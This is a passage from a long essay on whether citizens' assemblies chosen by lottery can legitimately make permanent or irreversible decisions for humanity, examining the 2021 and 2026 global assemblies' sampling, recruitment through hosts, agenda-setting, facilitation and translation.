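By that standard, some lasting commitments look good. Under a 1991 protocol, the countries that govern Antarctica banned mining there with no end date, though from 2048 any of the voting members can call for a conference to review the agreement. People in 2100 who want the minerals can change the rule and dig, but they could not restore the landscape if the present generation had already mined it. The ban deprives people who might have used the minerals in the meantime, but it protects future people's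 freedom to choose in a way that mining would not.

The law professor Michael Dorf argues that constitutional rights in the United States have typically come at the end of a struggle to change things. He disputes the idea that such rights mainly protect a society's deep values from backsliding. The Nineteenth Amendment, for example, which gave women the vote, did not preserve an existing agreement that the sexes were equal. If an earlier generation had put its voting rules beyond amendment, women would have had a harder fight.

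In March 1861, a few weeks before the Civil War, the US Congress sent the states a constitutional amendment that would have forbidden any later amendment allowing Congress to abolish slavery where it existed. It had passed both houses with two-thirds majorities, but only a handful of states ratified it, and in 1865 the country abolished slavery instead. The supporters of the 1861 amendment also believed they were protecting something important, so sincerity and a large majority are weak safeguards against making a bad commitment permanent.

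### Members who speak for later generations

If future people can't be members, perhaps present members can represent them. John and MacAskill propose "futures assemblies", permanent citizens' assemblies whose only task is to represent future generations. Each would have 50 to 250 members, chosen by lottery, who would serve full time for about two years on a salary like a legislator's, set their own agenda and summon experts. Their advice to governments would not be binding. John and MacAskill think it would carry nearly the authority of a consensus among the whole population, and that governments would somewhat damage their reputations by ignoring it. No government had created such a body when they wrote.

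They also sketch a much more powerful institution for the longer term, an upper house of parliament that would have to approve every law on behalf of future generations. Its members would be chosen by lottery, with some seats reserved for experts. Their pensions would depend on how their decisions had turned out decades later, possibly as judged by the members at that time, who would know that their own successors would judge them. In *Empowering Future People by Empowering the Young?*, John applies similar retrospective accountability to assemblies of young citizens.

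The pension scheme is clever because it gives later people some leverage over earlier ones, which almost nothing else does. But the later people could only reward or punish. If the house of 2040 approved something irreversible and the house of 2080 thought it a disaster, the later members could cut some pensions but could not undo the damage. They might also approve of a decision only because they had grown up with its results.

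Researchers in Japan have tested a simpler method called Future Design, which dates from the early 2010s. People imagine that they belong to a later generation and argue from that position. In *Future design* (2025), the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo reviews the results, which come largely from his own work with collaborators.

The first experiment used groups of three people, and each group stood for a generation. A group could take a larger sum of money, which reduced what the next group could get, or a smaller sum, which left the next group's choices as good as its own. The smaller sum was chosen by 28% of groups, and by 60% when one of the three members had to speak for future people.

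In Dhaka, Bangladesh, the same change had no effect, and about 30% of groups chose the sustainable option with or without a member who spoke for the future. The researchers then had all three players choose first as the next generation and again as themselves, with a majority vote if the two choices conflicted. The share of groups choosing the sustainable option rose above 80%. In a field experiment in Nepal, people only had to give reasons for their choice, knowing that the organizers would publish those reasons and keep them for later generations. This raised sustainable choices from 64% to 85%.

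The town of Yahaba in northern Japan used the method outside the laboratory in 2015, when it was planning for 2060. Residents who discussed the future from the present tended to raise current worries, such as a shortage of nursing homes. Others wore short festival coats and spoke as residents of 2060. They wanted to turn a local mountain into a nature park in honour of Kenji Miyazawa, a writer who had climbed it. In a later exercise on the water supply, residents proposed raising their own rates, and the town adopted the increase. According to Osaka University, Yahaba also used the method for its main administrative plan in 2019, and many participants in one of its exercises came to hold both generations' viewpoints at once.

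These encouraging results are mainly about generosity. They show that people will often give up money for their successors if someone prompts them to think about it, and that the prompt has to suit the place. But everyone in the games knew that the next group would want more money, whereas nobody in Yahaba could check whether the people of 2060 would care about Miyazawa. Saijo also says that the long-term effects need more study, and that the method may not transfer easily to countries with other traditions of government.

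### Whether a proxy can consent

A member who speaks for future people can make sure that an assembly considers their interests, but consenting for them is harder to justify. When a lawyer accepts a settlement for a client, the client has chosen the lawyer and can dismiss her. Future people have appointed nobody, and if two members disagree about what people in 2060 will want, no one from 2060 can settle the argument.

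Parents are a better comparison, because they too consent on behalf of someone who didn't appoint them. They can agree to an urgent, irreversible operation, but they can't promise a daughter in marriage or commit a son to a monastery for life, at least in countries that take children's rights seriously. The philosopher Joel Feinberg explained such limits by a child's "right to an open future", which adults hold in trust until the child can use it. Parents have the most authority over irreversible matters when waiting would do serious harm, and the least when the child could just as well decide later.

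Assembly members who act for future generations would seem to be in much the same position. They could defensibly make an irreversible commitment to prevent a catastrophe, since people killed by it couldn't choose anything. They would have a weak claim to settle a contested question of values that could wait. Their authority would come from necessity, so it would go no further than the emergency required.

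### Putting off the irreversible

MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord both argue that humanity should postpone such choices where it can. Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) recommends first reducing the risks that could destroy civilization, then taking time for what he calls the Long Reflection, a period in which people would work out what kind of future they want before committing to it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill worries that one set of values could become locked in for a very long time. He favors keeping options open and letting many ways of living compete, so that moral views can keep improving.

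The economic argument for waiting goes back to a 1974 paper by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher on environmental preservation. Suppose an irreversible project has a 70% chance of a gain of 20 and a 30% chance of a loss of 30. Going ahead now is worth 14 minus 9, or 5 on average. If ten years of research would reveal which outcome to expect, people could wait and go ahead only if they expected the gain. Waiting would then be worth 14 on average, minus any loss from the delay, so it is the better choice if that loss is less than 9. If they would learn nothing from the research, they should go ahead now.

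Somebody would also have to enforce the delay. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a Long Reflection would require a very strong world government to stop people from acting in the meantime, and such a government might never give up its power. MacAskill describes a related difficulty he calls the lock-in paradox. To avoid committing to one set of values too early, people may have to lock in some institutions, such as protections for free debate. This is close to Holmes's defence of fixed procedures, and it means even advocates of openness need a few durable rules.

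Postponement can also become a habit. In 1996 the World Health Assembly recommended that laboratories destroy the last known stocks of smallpox virus in 1999, but it has repeatedly put off their destruction. Each delay keeps the virus available for research and means it could still leak. The delays may have been wise, but governments have in effect been choosing to keep the virus.

### A ban that has to be renewed

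A review date lets an assembly act now without claiming to decide for all time. For example, a worldwide ban on starting pregnancies with genetically edited embryos would prevent changes that children pass on to their descendants. If the ban were permanent, it would have to be right for every later generation. With a review date, later generations could decide whether to renew it.

| Year | Step |
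| --- | --- |
| 2030 | An assembly drafts the ban and publishes its reasons, its forecasts and the minority's objections. States ratify the ban for 15 years. |
| 2043 | Different organizers draw a new assembly. Its members compare the forecasts with what has happened and hear from families with inherited diseases, among others. |
| 2045 | The ban ends unless states ratify a new proposal. If they haven't finished, it continues for two more years, once only. |
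| 2058 | If the ban is still in force, a third assembly begins the next review, for a decision in 2060. |

The two-year extension guards against deadlock deciding the question by accident. The 1994 American ban on assault weapons had a ten-year limit and ended in 2004 when Congress failed to renew it. Other designs keep the existing rule in force unless people choose to change it. New York asks its voters every 20 years whether to call a convention to revise the state constitution, and in 2017 about 83% voted no. This approach avoids the gap in government that Madison feared, but gives up some of the pressure Jefferson wanted.

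Regular reviews would give opponents of the ban the same advantage that annual panels give a persistent minority. If 55% of humanity would favour renewal after deliberation, a purely random assembly of 101 people would still vote against it about 16% of the time. Over six reviews, the chance of at least one such vote would be 64%. A single lapse could let in genetic changes that no later assembly could remove. If two separately drawn assemblies had to agree to end the ban, the chance over six reviews would fall to about 14%. With one assembly of 1,001, it would be under 1%. Ratification by states would be a further check, but it would be better not to rely on it to correct for an unlucky draw.

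By 2045, roughly three in ten of the world's adults would be people who were too young for the first draw or not yet born. By 2060, the share would be about half, and a child born the day after the original decision would be eligible for a seat. None of these people would have agreed to the 2030 ban, but they would have a real opportunity to end it, so tacit assent would mean something like what Madison and Paine wanted it to mean.

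The states that ratify in 2030 authorize a 15-year ban and a duty to seek a new mandate when it ends. They need a mandate only from people alive at the time, for a period most of them will live through. States ratifying a permanent clause would need a mandate from everyone who will ever be subject to it, which nobody can obtain. The renewable ban still binds children who come of age before 2045, as any law does.

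A review date would be of little use for an irreversible act. If people released an inheritable genetic change in 2030 and it spread widely, the assembly that later reviewed the decision could not reverse it.

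## Whether a hundred people can stand for eight billion

Even a 15-year mandate would depend on the claim that an assembly's members resemble the people who have to live with their decision. Defenders of sortition mostly take this for granted, and Lafont accepts it for the sake of argument. The claim looks most plausible if a computer draws names from a complete list of humanity and everyone drawn agrees to take part, which no organizer can arrange.

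### A perfect lottery

The accuracy of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population, so 100 people would represent the world about as well as they would represent Toronto. When opinion is evenly split, the 95% margin of error is 0.98 divided by the square root of the number of members, or about 10 percentage points for 100 members. If half of humanity would favour a proposal after deliberation, about 95% of perfectly random samples of 100 would show support between 40% and 60%. With 1,000 members the margin is about 3 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes almost 10,000.

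A 10-point margin of error is small enough for useful advice, but it can change the result of a close vote. An assembly of 100 would have a 13% chance of passing a proposal that only 45% of people favour. With 1,000 members, that chance would fall to about one in 1,500.

Requiring more votes also reduces the risk. The table shows how often a perfect sample of 100 would pass a proposal, depending on its support in the whole population.

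| Votes needed out of 100 | If 45% of people would favour it | If 60% would | If 70% would |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 13% | 97% | Over 99.9% |
| 60 | 0.2% | 54% | 99% |
| 67 | 0.0008% | 9% | 78% |
| 75 | One in a billion | 0.1% | 16% |

With a threshold of 67 votes, the assembly is very unlikely to approve a proposal that most people oppose. But reaching the threshold doesn't prove that two-thirds of people agree, because a proposal with 60% support would still get at least 67 votes about 9% of the time. To keep the chance of approval below 5% for every proposal with less than two-thirds support, the assembly would have to require 75 votes, and it would then reject most proposals that 70% of people favour. Unless waiting also does lasting harm, it is probably right to err towards rejecting a permanent commitment, because people can reconsider a proposal that narrowly failed but can't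 reverse one that narrowly passed.

By this arithmetic, if the 2026 assembly's 105 members were a perfect sample, the 90 votes for even its least popular call would imply that between 78% and 91% of humanity would have agreed after going through the same process. Luck in the draw can't explain a majority that large, so anyone who doubts the result has to look at who took part and what they heard.

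Small groups fare much worse. A group that makes up 1% of humanity, about the population of Germany, would have no member in 37% of samples of 100. A group that makes up 0.1%, about the population of Sierra Leone, would have none in 90% of them, and even an assembly of 1,000 would include no one from it 37% of the time. Most of the world's peoples are far smaller than that. The United Nations estimates that about 476 million Indigenous people belong to more than 5,000 groups, an average of under 100,000 people each. A typical sample of 100 would include five or six Indigenous people, but a group of average size would have a member in fewer than one in 800 samples. A single member could describe their people's situation, but nobody could infer the whole people's views from that one person.

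These figures are valid only if members make up their minds independently. In 2021 they did most of their work in about 20 small groups, and people who talk together for weeks influence each other. Suppose the correlation between votes within each group of five was 0.2, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that everyone in a group votes the same way. The 100 members would then provide about as much information as 56 independent people, and the margin of error would rise to 13 points.

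### The lottery of 2021

Nobody has a complete list of the world's people, so the organizers of the first global assembly used a NASA database of population density to pick 100 points on a map, according to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*. Points were more likely to fall where more people lived, but the organizers set caps so that the most populous countries would not get too many. They also put the code online and streamed the draw.

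They then looked for a community host near each point. Hosts were local organizations, such as libraries, sports clubs or faith groups, that would recruit a member and support that person throughout. Each host was supposed to find four to six candidates within 200 kilometres. A circle with that radius is nearly as big as Greece, and in Bangladesh it can contain more than 100 million people. Members' locations were therefore only roughly set by the map, and hosts decided who in each area had a chance of being selected. The hosts found 675 candidates. A final lottery chose one from each location so that the members together matched the world's population on gender, age, education and attitude to climate change.

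The points fell in 49 countries and territories. China and India got 18 each, almost exactly their shares of the world's population, and the United States got five. Based on population figures in the evaluation by Curato and colleagues, about 78% of humanity lived in a place with at least one member. Japan, Mexico and Vietnam had none, while Singapore and the Palestinian territories, each with about 0.07% of the world's people, had one each. Such results are normal in a random draw, since a country of Japan's size would be left out of a draw of 100 about one time in five.

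The draw also selected no one from the Bahamas, Haiti, Puerto Rico or the Pacific islands, which are among the places most affected by climate change. This was only partly bad luck. The independent Pacific island countries, some of which might disappear, have roughly 13 million people. If everyone in the world had an equal chance of selection, about 85% of 100-person assemblies would include none of them.

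On the traits that the organizers measured, the members matched the world closely.

| Trait | World population | Assembly members |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Female | 49.6% | 50% |
| Under 25, among people over 15 | 20.6% | 20% |
| 60 or older, among people over 15 | 18.1% | 17% |
| No schooling, or left school before 12 | 32.5% | 32% |
| Left school at 20 or later | 16% | 21% |
| Think climate change is a global crisis | 58.9% | 60% |

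Apart from having somewhat too many highly educated members, the assembly matched the world's population more closely than a perfect lottery usually would, because the organizers chose the final group to fit demographic targets. A third of the members had little or no schooling, a larger share than in almost any other international body. But the close match only shows that the final draw worked as intended. Members could still be unusual in ways that nobody measured, and the way hosts found candidates gives some reason to think they were.

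### Friends of the hosts

The Global Assembly's *Terms of Reference for Community Hosts* told hosts to recruit in the street or by knocking on doors. A separate protocol required at least two degrees of separation between host and member, so a host could not recruit a friend. Yet some members told evaluators in interviews that they knew their hosts from language courses or working together in civil society organizations, and others described their hosts as friends.

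The hosts had understandable reasons. Covid lockdowns ruled out door-knocking in many places, and some hosts were based far from the point on the map. Hosts in authoritarian countries found it difficult to approach strangers about a political event. One host in a Latin American city thought stopping people in the street was too dangerous and told the evaluators, "Maybe in Europe you can do it, but here, no."

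Curato and colleagues interpret this in two ways. It may have been unfair, because it favoured people with connections to community organizations. Or the rules may have been unrealistic, since in some close-knit communities a host will know nearly everyone and a completely impersonal lottery is impossible. Both seem true, but the sample is no more random if the hosts had no alternative. People who know the staff of a civic organization probably trust such organizations more than their neighbours do, which could affect how they vote on a proposal from a coalition of civic organizations.

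The pay made the choice of candidates more important. Each member received $700, more than Madagascar's annual economic output per person. The money allowed poor people to take part, but it also gave hosts something valuable to offer people they knew. The evaluators' 48 interviews show that hosts recruited acquaintances, but not how often, because the interviews included organizers and facilitators as well as members and concentrated on members from disadvantaged backgrounds.

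### What changed in 2026

The second assembly kept the map, the hosts and the final balancing draw. The Global Citizens' Assembly says the new rules gave everyone a "near-equal chance", subject to caps for countries and UN regions. The draw had to reach at least 60 countries, and people in the countries most vulnerable to climate change had a slightly higher chance. Wilson described this as a slight tilt towards the Global South and more vulnerable places, according to Democracy Without Borders.

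Giving vulnerable countries a few extra seats has little effect on the overall result. Suppose they have 20% of the world's people but get 25% of the seats, and support for a proposal is 20 points higher there than elsewhere. The extra seats raise the assembly's expected support by one point, far less than the margin of error from random selection. They couldn't account for 85% support, but the losing side in a 53 to 52 vote would have a fair complaint.

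In 2026, each host had to find five to ten candidates instead of four to six. A bigger pool allows more combinations in the final draw, so the assembly can match the population on more traits at once. But hosts still do the recruiting, and one who thinks the streets are unsafe could meet the higher target by asking more acquaintances.

The Global Citizens' Assembly says it keeps the number of members to around 100 because smaller groups have better conversations. That is a good reason to keep breakout groups small, but 1,000 members in 200 groups of five can talk as well as 100 members in 20 groups. The 2021 organizers hoped to have 1,000 members one day. At the $3,500 they gave each host that year, which included the member's pay, 1,000 members would cost $3.5 million before staff and other expenses. Plenary sessions and drafting would get harder, but the money would be small compared with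 the importance of a permanent worldwide decision.

### People who say yes

Even when national assemblies can invite people at random, they depend on who volunteers. Britain's climate assembly of 2020 sent letters to 30,000 households, and fewer than 2,000 people volunteered. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, explain that organizers have to give volunteers unequal chances of selection if they want a balanced assembly. If 800 of 1,000 volunteers have a university degree, and an assembly of 100 needs 70 members without one, any selection method that meets this target gives graduates an average chance of under 4% and the other volunteers an average chance of 35%.

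When there are quotas for several traits, an algorithm has to look for combinations of people who meet all of them. In 2021, Bailey Flanigan and colleagues worked out how to do this while keeping volunteers' chances as equal as the quotas allow. Their method, Leximin, gives each acceptable combination a probability of being the final assembly. It makes the lowest chance any volunteer has of a seat as high as possible, then does the same for the next lowest, and so on. Organizers can turn the result into a list of, say, 1,000 possible assemblies, publish it without names and draw one in public.

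In later work, Flanigan and others found that Leximin is easy to manipulate. In the example above, a graduate who hid her degree would raise her chance of selection about ninefold, and with more complicated quotas a well-informed liar can sometimes guarantee herself a seat. An alternative, Minimax, keeps the highest chance as low as possible, which leaves less to gain by lying but often gives many honest volunteers no chance. Baharav and Flanigan propose a compromise, Goldilocks, which minimizes the sum of two ratios, the highest chance divided by the average and the average divided by the lowest. In most of the real assembly data they tried, both the highest and the lowest chance came close to the best possible.

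Candidates could easily lie to get into a global assembly that has quotas for opinions. Hosts recruiting for the 2021 assembly had to find four candidates who considered climate change an emergency and two who did not. Anyone who learned this could claim whichever opinion the host still needed, and no organizer could check whether they really held it.

A larger limitation of these algorithms is that they can only divide the chances of selection among people who volunteered. Suppose 45% of the public would favour a proposal after deliberation, and 6% of these supporters are willing to join an assembly, compared with 4% of opponents. Supporters then make up 55% of volunteers. If the two sides don't differ in age, sex or schooling, quotas for those traits won't correct the imbalance. An assembly of 100 drawn from the volunteers would have a majority for the proposal about 82% of the time, and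 an assembly of 1,000 almost always would. Enlarging the assembly reduces the effect of chance in the draw, but makes the bias among volunteers more likely to decide the result.

de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, try to avoid accidental patterns by choosing as randomly as possible among all the panels that meet the quotas. An assembly can have the right number of women and the right number of older people even though every older member is a man. When they compared methods on data from real assembly lotteries, theirs did well on such combinations and on traits that had no quota. But it can't bring in people who never volunteered, and de Azevedo and Gölz do not suggest otherwise.

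Members who drop out can undo some of this work. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) found that across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada, young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities and people with insecure housing or the least education dropped out at higher rates. They propose using past dropout rates to choose stand-ins in advance, but with only two global assemblies so far, there would be little dropout data to use.

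Only two of the 100 members of the 2021 global assembly left before the end, fewer than one might expect given the power cuts and bad internet connections. The pay and the hosts' constant support probably helped. Where a host already knew the member, that closeness made the sample less random but may also have encouraged the member to stay.

### How far a panel's choice can miss

Resemblance matters mainly because a panel that resembles the public should choose what the public would choose. In *Can a Few Decide for Many?*, Caragiannis, Micha and Peters (2024) measure how far the panel's choice might fall short of the public's. They represent each person and each option as a point in a space. The farther an option is from a person, the less it suits that person. An option's social cost is its total distance from everyone in the population. The panel picks the option with the smallest total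 distance from its own members.

The metric distortion of a lottery is the average social cost of the options its panels would pick, divided by the social cost of the best option, in the worst possible arrangement of people and options. A score of 1 would mean sampling did no harm. In one example, ten people choose among three options with social costs of 39, 49 and 101. An unlucky panel of two picks the last, whose social cost is 2.6 times that of the best. The average ratio across all possible panels of two is about 1.7.

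Every lottery that gives each person an equal chance has a distortion below 3, even if it picks only one person. With plain random selection, the distortion approaches 1 as the panel grows, and the panel size needed does not depend on the size of the population. Keeping the average cost within a fraction ε of the best requires a panel size proportional to (1/ε²) × ln(*m*/ε), where *m* is the number of options. Doubling the number of options therefore requires few extra members, but halving the permitted error requires at least four times as many.

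These results give only a weak guarantee for a global assembly of 100 people. The proof gives a sufficient panel size of about 25/(2ε²) × ln(144*m*/ε). For an error of 10%, that is about 10,000 members with two options and 12,000 with ten. With 100 members and two options, the formula guarantees only that the average cost will be less than 1.9 times the minimum. Real panels would usually do much better than this worst case. When Caragiannis and colleagues drew panels of up to 40 people from survey data for Austria and the United States, the average distortion fell quickly towards 1.

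An average over many possible draws is less reassuring when a single draw will settle a matter permanently. With astronomically bad luck, plain random selection could produce a panel of the only 100 people in the world who like a terrible option, and the cost of that option could be about 83 million times the minimum. A method called Fair Greedy Capture prevents this. For a global panel of 100, it would find the 83 million people who are most alike, pick one of them at random, set the rest aside and repeat the process with those who remain. Even with the unluckiest draw, the cost of the panel's choice would be at most 127 times the minimum, which is a much better guarantee but still a weak one.

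Several of the assumptions are unrealistic. The model assumes that everyone who is picked will serve, which rules out bias among volunteers. Fair Greedy Capture also requires a measure of how close people are to each other. In their tests, Caragiannis and colleagues assumed that people who share more traits are closer, and gave each trait a random weight because nobody knows the right one. By the traits used in 2021, a herder in Chad and a shop assistant in Belgium could look almost identical if both were 40-year-old women who had left school at 14.

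The model also adds up everyone's costs, so a small loss to very many people can outweigh the destruction of a few. An option that ruined the lives of 100,000 islanders but saved everyone else a minor inconvenience could have the lowest social cost. A perfectly representative panel would then choose it, and low distortion would mean only that the panel had reproduced the majority's indifference.

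Members also have fixed positions in the model, so its results don't address Lafont's point that deliberation makes members less like the public. But deliberation may also bring a panel's choice closer to the best one. A ballot shows which option a member prefers but not how strongly, and a voting rule that relies only on individual rankings can't guarantee a distortion below 3 unless it uses chance. *Metric Distortion of Small-group Deliberation* (2025) proves that a voting rule can beat this limit if people first discuss the options in groups of three or four and each group reports which one suits it better overall. This is a good argument for breakout groups if members with a lot to lose manage to explain their stakes to the others.

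### Building an assembly from below

Halpern and colleagues suggest that a global assembly could grow out of smaller ones instead of starting from a map. People would sign up for assemblies of their town, their ethnic group or an issue they cared about. Two or more assemblies could then federate by creating a parent assembly and choosing its members by lottery from their own. Parent assemblies could federate in turn, until one covered the world.

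The lottery should meet three conditions. It should give each person an equal chance, give every child assembly seats in proportion to its population on average, and give each child assembly at least its proportional share, rounded down, in every draw. Halpern and colleagues show how to meet all three when each person belongs to one local assembly and towns feed into regions, regions into countries and so on. When assemblies of different kinds overlap, they can still meet the conditions in many cases, though a child assembly may end up one seat short.

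This design has advantages. Organizers would not have to start a new search for volunteers each time, and people would decide for themselves which groups mattered instead of fitting into an organizer's categories. A small people could have its own assembly, where members could work out a common position before anyone took it to a higher level.

But rounding down works against small groups. In a world assembly of 100, a group with 0.9% of the population is due nine-tenths of a seat, which rounds down to a guaranteed minimum of zero. If countries were the child assemblies, fewer than 20 would be certain of a seat. An assembly's population would also include only people who had signed up, so volunteer bias would enter at the start. A church or party good at enrolling people could win seats that more scattered groups would never get. Federation on its own doesn't produce a better sample of people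 who don't sign up, though it may be a good way for people to organize.

### Matching people's opinions

Even quotas that include opinions may not produce a full debate. In 2021, 32 of the 100 members did not think climate change was a global crisis, about the same proportion as worldwide. Yet when Curato and colleagues analysed the discussions in breakout groups, they found no denial of climate change and none of the deep criticism of capitalism that activists and scholars often make. The evidence the organizers supplied may partly explain this. Some members may also have accepted that the climate is changing without calling it a crisis, and people with unpopular opinions may keep quiet in a group of five.

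The evaluators recommend recruiting members with diverse views on climate change, for example by showing candidates images. Somebody would then have to decide which views to represent and how many seats to give each. This would be especially difficult for a new technology, because most people have no settled opinion about it. It seems better to choose members by their traits and have witnesses supply the missing arguments. A convincing advocate of ending economic growth can address an assembly without having a vote, and nobody has to decide what percentage of humanity she represents.

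### Equal seats and extra seats

Curato and colleagues also recommend that future assemblies include people from the areas that climate change affects most. The case is strong, since people who might lose their country have more at stake than people who might pay a little more for fuel. The all-affected principle entitles both groups to a say but doesn't require that they have equal influence.

Giving many extra seats to the people most affected by a decision would change what a vote means. Suppose 2% of the world's people would bear most of the harm from a project, and an assembly gives them 20 of its 100 seats. If all 20 vote against the project and 60% of the other members vote for it, it loses 52 to 48, although about 59% of humanity would support it. That may well be the right result if the project is irreversible and would ruin the 2%. But the assembly could no longer claim to have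 measured what humanity would decide, which is the main reason for drawing a representative sample.

Another idea is to represent small groups over time. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) looks at permanent assemblies, such as the one in Ostbelgien, whose panels change regularly. Its method would represent large groups in every panel and smaller ones across a series of panels. This is sensible for ordinary policy, where a group with no member this year may have one when the question comes back. But it doesn't help with a permanent commitment, because later panels can't change it.

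Organizers could avoid some of these difficulties by keeping proportional seats for the main vote and adding a second group drawn only from the people most affected, with a proposal needing a majority in both. The main vote would still reflect the world's population, and the second would show separately whether the most affected people agreed. Someone would still have to define who was most affected. This is easy for rising seas but much harder for a worldwide ban on gene editing, where people with inherited diseases and people who fear a new eugenics could both claim to be the most affected. When an irreversible act mainly affects one place, such as releasing modified insects on an island, it would be simplest to ask everyone who lives there.

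## Who sets the question, supplies the evidence and translates

Even a global assembly that perfectly resembled humanity would learn most of what it knew about its subject from the organizers, and most members would learn it through a translator. CAST's *Citizens Climate Assemblies* (2021) notes that the design of a climate assembly has an important influence on what its members recommend. Organizers can therefore shape a result without meaning to and without interfering with the vote.

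### The order of the votes

Suppose 100 members have to choose between a permanent worldwide ban on a technology, a 15-year ban that states can renew, and no ban.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 35 | Permanent ban | Renewable ban | No ban |
| 33 | Renewable ban | No ban | Permanent ban |
| 32 | No ban | Permanent ban | Renewable ban |

The 32 members in the bottom row don't want a ban, but if there has to be one, they would rather make it permanent than argue about it every 15 years. The permanent ban beats the renewable ban by 67 to 33, the renewable ban beats no ban by 68 to 32, and no ban beats the permanent ban by 65 to 35. If the organizers hold one vote between two of the options and then put the winner against the third, the third option always wins. They can get any of the three results by choosing which option to keep for last,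 even though every member votes honestly and every count is correct.

Circular preferences like these may be rare, but organizers can easily leave out an option. If the organizers had asked these members only which kind of ban they wanted, 67 would have chosen the permanent one. If they had asked only whether to have a permanent ban, 65 would have said no.

The 2021 assembly had an open question, but the organizers' documents differ on who chose it. The Global Assembly wrote in its account of the process that its Knowledge and Wisdom Committee, a group of nine experts, had chosen the question, but wrote in its guide for facilitators that the committee had only "informed" the choice. The guide also has two versions of the question, which begins "How should humanity" in the introduction and "How can humanity" in the script for the first session.

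These discrepancies hardly matter for a set of recommendations, but anyone claiming a mandate for a permanent decision would need a clear record of what the members had agreed to answer. The choice between "can" and "should" determines whether the question is about what is possible or what is right.

### Five years instead of twenty

An open question can still lead to a narrow discussion. Curato and colleagues read the committee's minutes, the learning materials and a sample of transcripts from the small groups, and compared the arguments in them with those common in the worldwide climate debate. Members mostly assumed that cleaner technology or better policy could solve the problem without much change to the economic system. Many also argued that rich countries bore the greatest responsibility. The discussions contained no climate denial or attacks on capitalism, and little about adaptation,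 or preparing for the damage that warming will do.

The committee's discussions had similar gaps. The committee had chosen to focus on what people could do in the next five years rather than open debates with a twenty-year horizon, so it set aside "degrowth", the idea that rich economies should deliberately shrink, in favour of topics such as reducing overconsumption. It also spent more time on cutting emissions than on adaptation. The evaluators suspect these choices partly explain what was missing from the members' discussions. They can't be sure, because there was no second assembly with a different committee, and members might not have raised degrowth anyway.

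The absence of climate denial is the least worrying gap, since people who have studied the evidence could reasonably drop a mistaken belief. Whether rich economies should keep growing is partly a question of values, and members had little chance to consider it. The neglect of adaptation is probably the most serious gap, because poor countries need adaptation most. De Pryck and colleagues write that the focus on emissions could look like a preference for the concerns of wealthier countries. Most members came from poorer countries, and adaptation still got little attention, so a representative membership doesn't guarantee that the agenda will reflect the concerns of the people represented.

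A five-year horizon is reasonable for urgent advice to governments, but for a permanent commitment it would leave out almost all of the time people would live with the result.

The choice of speakers may have mattered too. According to the Global Assembly, members discussed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 20 October 2021. The next day they discussed a right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, and heard from Jojo Mehta, who runs a campaign to make ecocide a crime. They began drafting their declaration that day, and it included both ideas.

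Members may simply have found these ideas convincing, but Curato and colleagues observed that the groups did not look closely at how a rule against ecocide would work or whether it would be effective. The groups justified the rule with broad principles such as fairness, which hardly anyone would oppose. The evaluators list 18 expert speakers and their topics, none of which was the case against such a rule. Five of the 18, all in the later sessions, belonged to the committee that had chosen the earlier speakers.

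### Teachers and pupils

In *Global facilitation revisited*, Morán, Stasiak and colleagues report on interviews with 19 of the 20 people who led the small groups. The organizers gave these facilitators a detailed script, which some called a "bible" or a "lifeline", and at first they sometimes read questions aloud word for word. Only one had helped design the process. Many facilitators said members rarely disagreed, which they blamed on the lack of time, the difficulty of the material and what they saw as one-sided information.

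Members often compared the assembly to a school, and treated the facilitators as teachers and the experts as the people who knew the answers. One member from Central Africa told the evaluators that they trusted only the experts and facilitators, not the other members. Most experts had recorded their talks on video, so members could seldom question them. When one member wondered why a speaker from the Cook Islands had talked only about women artisans, the facilitator's job did not include answering, and the discussion went no further. A facilitator complained that people repeated the text they had read "in other words", and that asking what they thought or felt didn't help.

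Politeness also kept disagreements hidden. A member from Southeast Asia wanted to raise a concern about a Chinese-owned coal plant on their home island but said nothing, to avoid offending a Chinese member of the group. In the final survey, which 70 members answered, 55% thought only a few of the others held different views, and 21% thought none did. Yet about a third of the members had said when recruited that climate change was not a global crisis.

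The members learned a lot, which is a good reason to join an assembly. But if they mostly learn from one set of materials and avoid arguing about it, a large final majority is weaker evidence that the proposal can survive criticism. A member who lives near a coal plant, for example, may know something that would change other members' votes.

By the fourth or fifth session, facilitators were asking for more time and simpler exercises, and the organizers often agreed. Facilitators in earlier time zones sent advice to those with later sessions. Some facilitators extended or dropped activities on the spot. These changes probably improved the discussions, but they also meant that the 20 groups did not all follow the same process. The evaluators also saw some facilitators give their own interpretations of the evidence and occasionally express their own values.

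The editors recorded which comments went into each statement, which was a good safeguard for the drafting. But they worked from notes, so they could not recover a point that a translator had dropped or that a member had been too polite to make.

### Nobody independent to complain to

Curato and colleagues report that 85% of the members came from the "majority world", the poorer regions where most people live. In contrast, 60% of the ten-person central organizing group came from the "minority world", the richer and historically more powerful countries. Six of the ten were based in Europe. De Pryck and colleagues, some of whom worked on the same evaluation, put the share of members from the Global South at 77%, presumably because they draw the line between rich and poor countries differently. On either figure, most members came from poorer regions, unlike most of the central organizers.

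People from poorer countries did much of the work, making up 62% of the facilitators and 85% of the notetakers. People in richer countries kept most of the power to set the agenda and raise money, partly because they already knew the funders. The regional coordinators, who recruited and supported the community hosts, could pass on criticism, but the central group made the important decisions.

The evaluators suggest making the central group resemble the assembly's members. That would be fairer and might have put adaptation on the agenda sooner. But organizers from Nairobi can steer an assembly as easily as organizers from London, so it matters at least as much whether anyone can overrule the organizers.

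In 2021 no independent board supervised the organizers or heard complaints. The evaluators found isolated cases in which hosts had not passed on money for expenses or members had not received their pay. Some coordinators proposed an oversight committee where members could take such complaints. A member who thought the editors had distorted a clause would also have had to complain to the people in charge of the editors. The evaluators themselves had ties to the assembly. Their lead author had chaired one of its advisory committees, and another had been a notetaker. Their report is critical enough that these ties probably did not protect the organizers much.

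### Most members depended on a translator

The organizers chose English as the assembly's common language, although members spoke at least 13 languages and 64% of members needed a translator. Community hosts translated or found someone who could, and the quality of the translation varied. If a fisherman spoke in Bengali, for example, his translator put the remark into English, a notetaker wrote it down, and the editors merged it with similar comments from other rooms. He then needed a translation of the draft to check whether it included his point.

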